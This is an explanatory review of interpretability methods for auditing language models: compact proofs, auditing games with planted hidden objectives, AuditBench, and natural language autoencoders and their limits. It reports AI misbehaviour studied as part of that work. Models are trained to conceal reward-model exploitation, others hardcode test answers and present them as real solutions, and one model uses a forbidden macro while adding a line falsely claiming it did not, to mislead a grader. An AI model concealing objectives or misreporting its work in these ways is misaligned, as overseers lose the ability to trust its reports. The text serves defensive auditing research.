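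Researchers could shorten the list by grouping circuits that use different parts but do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this approach. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a discovery method found different circuits when the inputs changed but the task stayed the same, and those circuits were functionally interchangeable. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits obtained by varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable, so reporting only one of them would hide a real disagreement about how the model works.

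## What a decomposition must offer an auditor

An auditor has to decide whether a model is safe to use, whereas researchers can stop after reporting every explanation that passes their tests. To decide, the auditor has to find any harmful behaviour the model has, or give good reasons to think it has none, even though such behaviour may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried.

Suppose we add a part D to the three-part model whose output was 3 − 3 + 2. D adds 10 to the output when the prompt contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise. If an auditor decomposes the output on a million prompts without the phrase, the terms always sum exactly to the output, and D's term is always 0. To learn what D does, the auditor needs an account of D that predicts which untested prompts would make it active.

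An auditor also needs several things from the account that exactness doesn't guarantee. The account must cover whatever the named parts leave out. If a learned dictionary captures 80% of the variance in the activations, D's effect may be in the other 20%. The account must also be short enough for a person to read or a computer to check. Repeating the analysis with another random seed should give much the same account, but many learned features change from seed to seed. Finally, the account has to reveal things that simpler methods, such as talking to the model, would miss.

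### Proving that a model finds the largest number

It is hard for an account to be both short and complete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off on a small task. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. For each model, the researchers wanted to prove a lower bound b on its accuracy:

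b ≤ average of score(x) over all inputs x

where score(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

Running the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 four-number sequences proves its exact accuracy. But this proof requires no understanding of the model, and adding a fifth number to each sequence would make the proof at least 64 times longer.

A proof shorter than checking every sequence needs a reason why correct answers on some sequences guarantee correct answers on others. Gross and colleagues found that the head copies whatever it attends to and attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The logits are an exact sum of what the head writes and a direct contribution from the last number. Using this structure, they proved, roughly, that a model must get 5, 9, 40, 12 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These sequences also have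 40 as their largest number and end in 12, but they contain at most one of the other two numbers, as in 5, 5, 40, 12. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
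|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without a correction for worst cases that can't occur together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times less computation than running every sequence, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points looser. The shorter proofs give looser bounds mostly because of what the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume worst-case values for the unexplained parts, much like the adversarial ablations used in parameter decomposition. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that the explanation fitted more closely.

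These worst-case assumptions are a serious obstacle to using the method on larger models. For example, the product of matrices that determines the head's attention is almost exactly rank one, so replacing it with a rank-one matrix in a proof introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the product separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. The errors don't in fact combine in the worst possible way, but nobody has a short explanation of why they don't, and Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks no such explanation exists.

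An auditor would also need a different theorem. A bound of 95.3% allows for mistakes on almost 800,000 sequences, and an auditor can learn little about rare behaviour from even a tight bound on average accuracy. A model that failed on a single secret sequence would still be right more than 99.9999% of the time. The method works for any precisely defined score, so a proof could in principle bound how often a model does something harmful, but harm is hard to define that precisely for a language model.

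### Virtues of a good explanation

One explanation can be better than another for reasons other than length and tightness. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a longer list of virtues from the philosophy of science, partly because two earlier studies of the same algorithmic task had reached inconsistent explanations that both appeared valid. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

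Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to new data. Accuracy is the same thing for the data used to construct the explanation, so the lookup table of weight components described earlier is accurate but not fruitful. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log accuracy(E) − complexity(E)

Suppose we measure both terms in bits, and someone adds an exception to an explanation to account for a surprising result. If the exception makes the data 8 times more probable, the first term rises by 3 bits. But if the exception takes 10 bits to describe, the total falls by 7 bits, so it isn't worth adding.

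Another virtue, co-explanation, is particularly relevant to audits. It measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately:

co-explanation = log (P(all the observations) / product of P(each observation))

For example, if an explanation gives each of two odd behaviours a probability of ½ and implies that they always occur together, the probability of seeing both is ½, instead of the ¼ it would be if they were independent. The co-explanation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit. An auditor who finds that a model puts chocolate in every recipe and also asks for tips would like to find one cause for both.

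Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs are promising because they take many of the explanatory virtues into account, and that current methods often neglect two of these virtues, simplicity and co-explanation. The virtues are reasons to expect an explanation to be true, but an auditor also needs it to be useful. Researchers can test usefulness by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

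### A planted objective

The model with the chocolate recipes is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues trained for an auditing game in 2025. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first stage used documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover that its odd behaviours all came from trying to get high scores from reward models.

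*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, some of which could use a sparse autoencoder. Those agents succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented study.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to use such a dictionary to rule out hidden objectives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. In a real audit, such data may be extremely rare, or no particular documents may be responsible for the hidden objective. The autoencoder trained on ordinary data would have given an exact sum once its error term was added, but the agents still couldn't use it to find the objective.

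### Internal tools against prompting

One model can't show which tools work best in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting hardcoded answers to programming tests as real solutions. They trained some of the models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, then trained all of them not to reveal it.

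An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. With only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools didn't use the model's internals. One raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI system write varied text openings, which the model continued without the usual chat format. Similar tools reached 53.2% by making the model write the user's messages and 51.6% by making it begin its reply with chosen words. The same three methods didn't help when the agent had to run them itself.

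Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The tools' effect depended heavily on how the audited model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned not to confess to it.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools on success |
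|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Examples, plus penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples, plus penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

Internal tools sometimes helped a great deal. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But with either of two prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Overall, the autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

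A tool can also provide the right evidence without leading to the right answer. For the model that hardcoded its answers, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding.

A more capable agent might have made the connection, so these results depend partly on the agent's ability. They also don't cover attribution graphs or parameter decomposition. Because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark measures how often an auditor finds one, but not how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

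### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces an autoencoder's dictionary with ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer.

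The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, and in early experiments it sometimes turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The FVE starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 and ends at 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is missing from the reconstruction.

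Anthropic used NLAs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the NLA's text referred to Russian long before the model switched languages, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data.

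During its assessment, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's text described this line as a way to mislead the grader. The model never said this in its output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions that the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 also used NLAs to look for hidden reasoning about graders.

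NLAs also suggest that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. The measure also fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made tests more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards the idea that it was being tested.

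On the planted objective, agents with an NLA trained only on ordinary data found the common cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. None of these agents could search the model's training data. When agents could search the collection that contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA didn't help.

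### Whether the descriptions are true

The NLA's text often contains false statements about the prompt, such as quotations that don't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several token positions. But they could check only claims about the prompt this way, not claims about what the model was thinking.

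Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that better training wouldn't remove this problem. A false claim about what an activation does can get the same reconstruction score as a true one, because the score depends only on how closely the reconstructor reproduces the activation from the text.

They find support for this in one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments. Deleting true claims about the prompt from the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the prompt also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. We would expect this if the score rewards closeness and true claims do well because they tend to be the closest.

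Other results show that a tool can recover an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar tool by Chalnev. The right activation could be identified from the tool's description 95.7% of the time, out of 1,000 candidates, but simple linear classifiers were better than the tool at sorting the same activations into categories.

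Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA's descriptions can become less informative even as its reconstruction improves. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and regularly tested whether the descriptions revealed useful information, such as how the model had solved a maths problem or when it thought a book was written. Scores on both tests rose sharply during the first 100 training steps, then declined over the next 400 while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the NLA may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. Scores on another test, of whether an NLA reveals that the model has made something up, varied so much between random seeds that they didn't use it to compare versions.

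Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support each of their case studies with evidence beyond reconstruction, which they don't treat as proof. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this internal state affects the choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions rather than a belief about what will earn a reward.

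They make a similar point about whether a model believes it is being tested. The checks show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than such a belief. They propose testing a sample of the NLA's causal claims by intervention, and reporting claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it. They would also publish the NLA's rate of false statements about the prompt as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that nobody can check.

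### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) directly tests whether internal tools help predict what a model will do. It begins with odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 answers that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to one answer in 30.

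They collected over a thousand such edits for each of two models. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It did this both without tools and with up to five uses of an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the three tools improved the investigator's predictions. Across variations of the test for Gemma, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result, so a weak investigator probably does not explain the failure. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

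This result counts against methods that only read activations, since the ability to predict changes is the main thing an explanation should add to an exact sum. But the test didn't allow patching or steering, because intervening inside the model could come close to running the experiment being predicted. We therefore can't conclude from it whether circuits confirmed by intervention would have helped.

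Karvonen and colleagues also suggest why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. Narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between the activations of an original model and a version trained to keep a word secret. This recovered the word in most cases. With natural behaviours like the randomNum mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of the prompt's many features matters.

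### Leads that someone can confirm

The practical argument for using these tools anyway is that if one leads an auditor to a real problem, it doesn't matter whether its account of the model was exact, unique or even mostly true. The researchers who traced the switch to Russian didn't have to trust the NLA, because they could read the faulty training examples themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend working this way, using the NLA to generate hypotheses and slower methods to test them.

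An auditor can afford to follow false leads if each one is cheap to check. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $2 in model fees on each of their investigations, not counting the cost of running the model under study. If an auditor could check leads at that price and only one in 20 was right, each confirmed problem would cost about $40. A tool that is usually wrong could therefore be more useful to an auditor than an exact decomposition that gives them nothing to test.

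The tool still has to give the auditor ideas they wouldn't have had anyway. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in four of the NLA case studies to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, including for the switch to Russian. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. The test also began with a behaviour someone had noticed, and Karvonen and colleagues agree that scanning many transcripts for signs of trouble is a different and legitimate use. In the macro case, for example, the NLA's text could have drawn a reader's attention to a line of code they might have overlooked.

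### When an audit finds nothing

The practical argument works only when the tool finds something. A developer who wants to release a model will often want to cite an audit that found no problems, which leaves no lead to confirm. How reassuring that result is depends on how often the audit would have missed a real problem.

Suppose that before the audit there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that the audit finds such objectives 15% of the time, the best rate for agents with an NLA and no training data, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective is

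(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The clean result reduced the probability of a hidden objective only from 50% to 46%. Repeating the audit would help if each attempt had an independent chance of success, since 20 attempts would then miss only about 4% of hidden objectives. But attempts with the same tool can all fail for the same reason. In the model with the planted objective, the output of an NLA that read activations from just before the middle layer often mentioned reward models. The output of an NLA trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model didn't, so rerunning it there would probably not have helped.

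An NLA covers only a small part of what happens in a model. It reads one layer and writes about 500 tokens per activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. To look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, this sampling detected suspicion less often than reading what the model had written.

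A compact proof has the opposite strengths. It covers every possible input and uses the worst case for anything left unexplained, but Gross and colleagues' proofs are for models with a single attention head. For large models, auditors have to estimate how much a tool misses by testing it on planted behaviours, and these estimates may not apply to a new model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. With the same assumptions as before, a clean result would reduce the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50% to 33% for the easiest type and to 44% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which type future models will most resemble.
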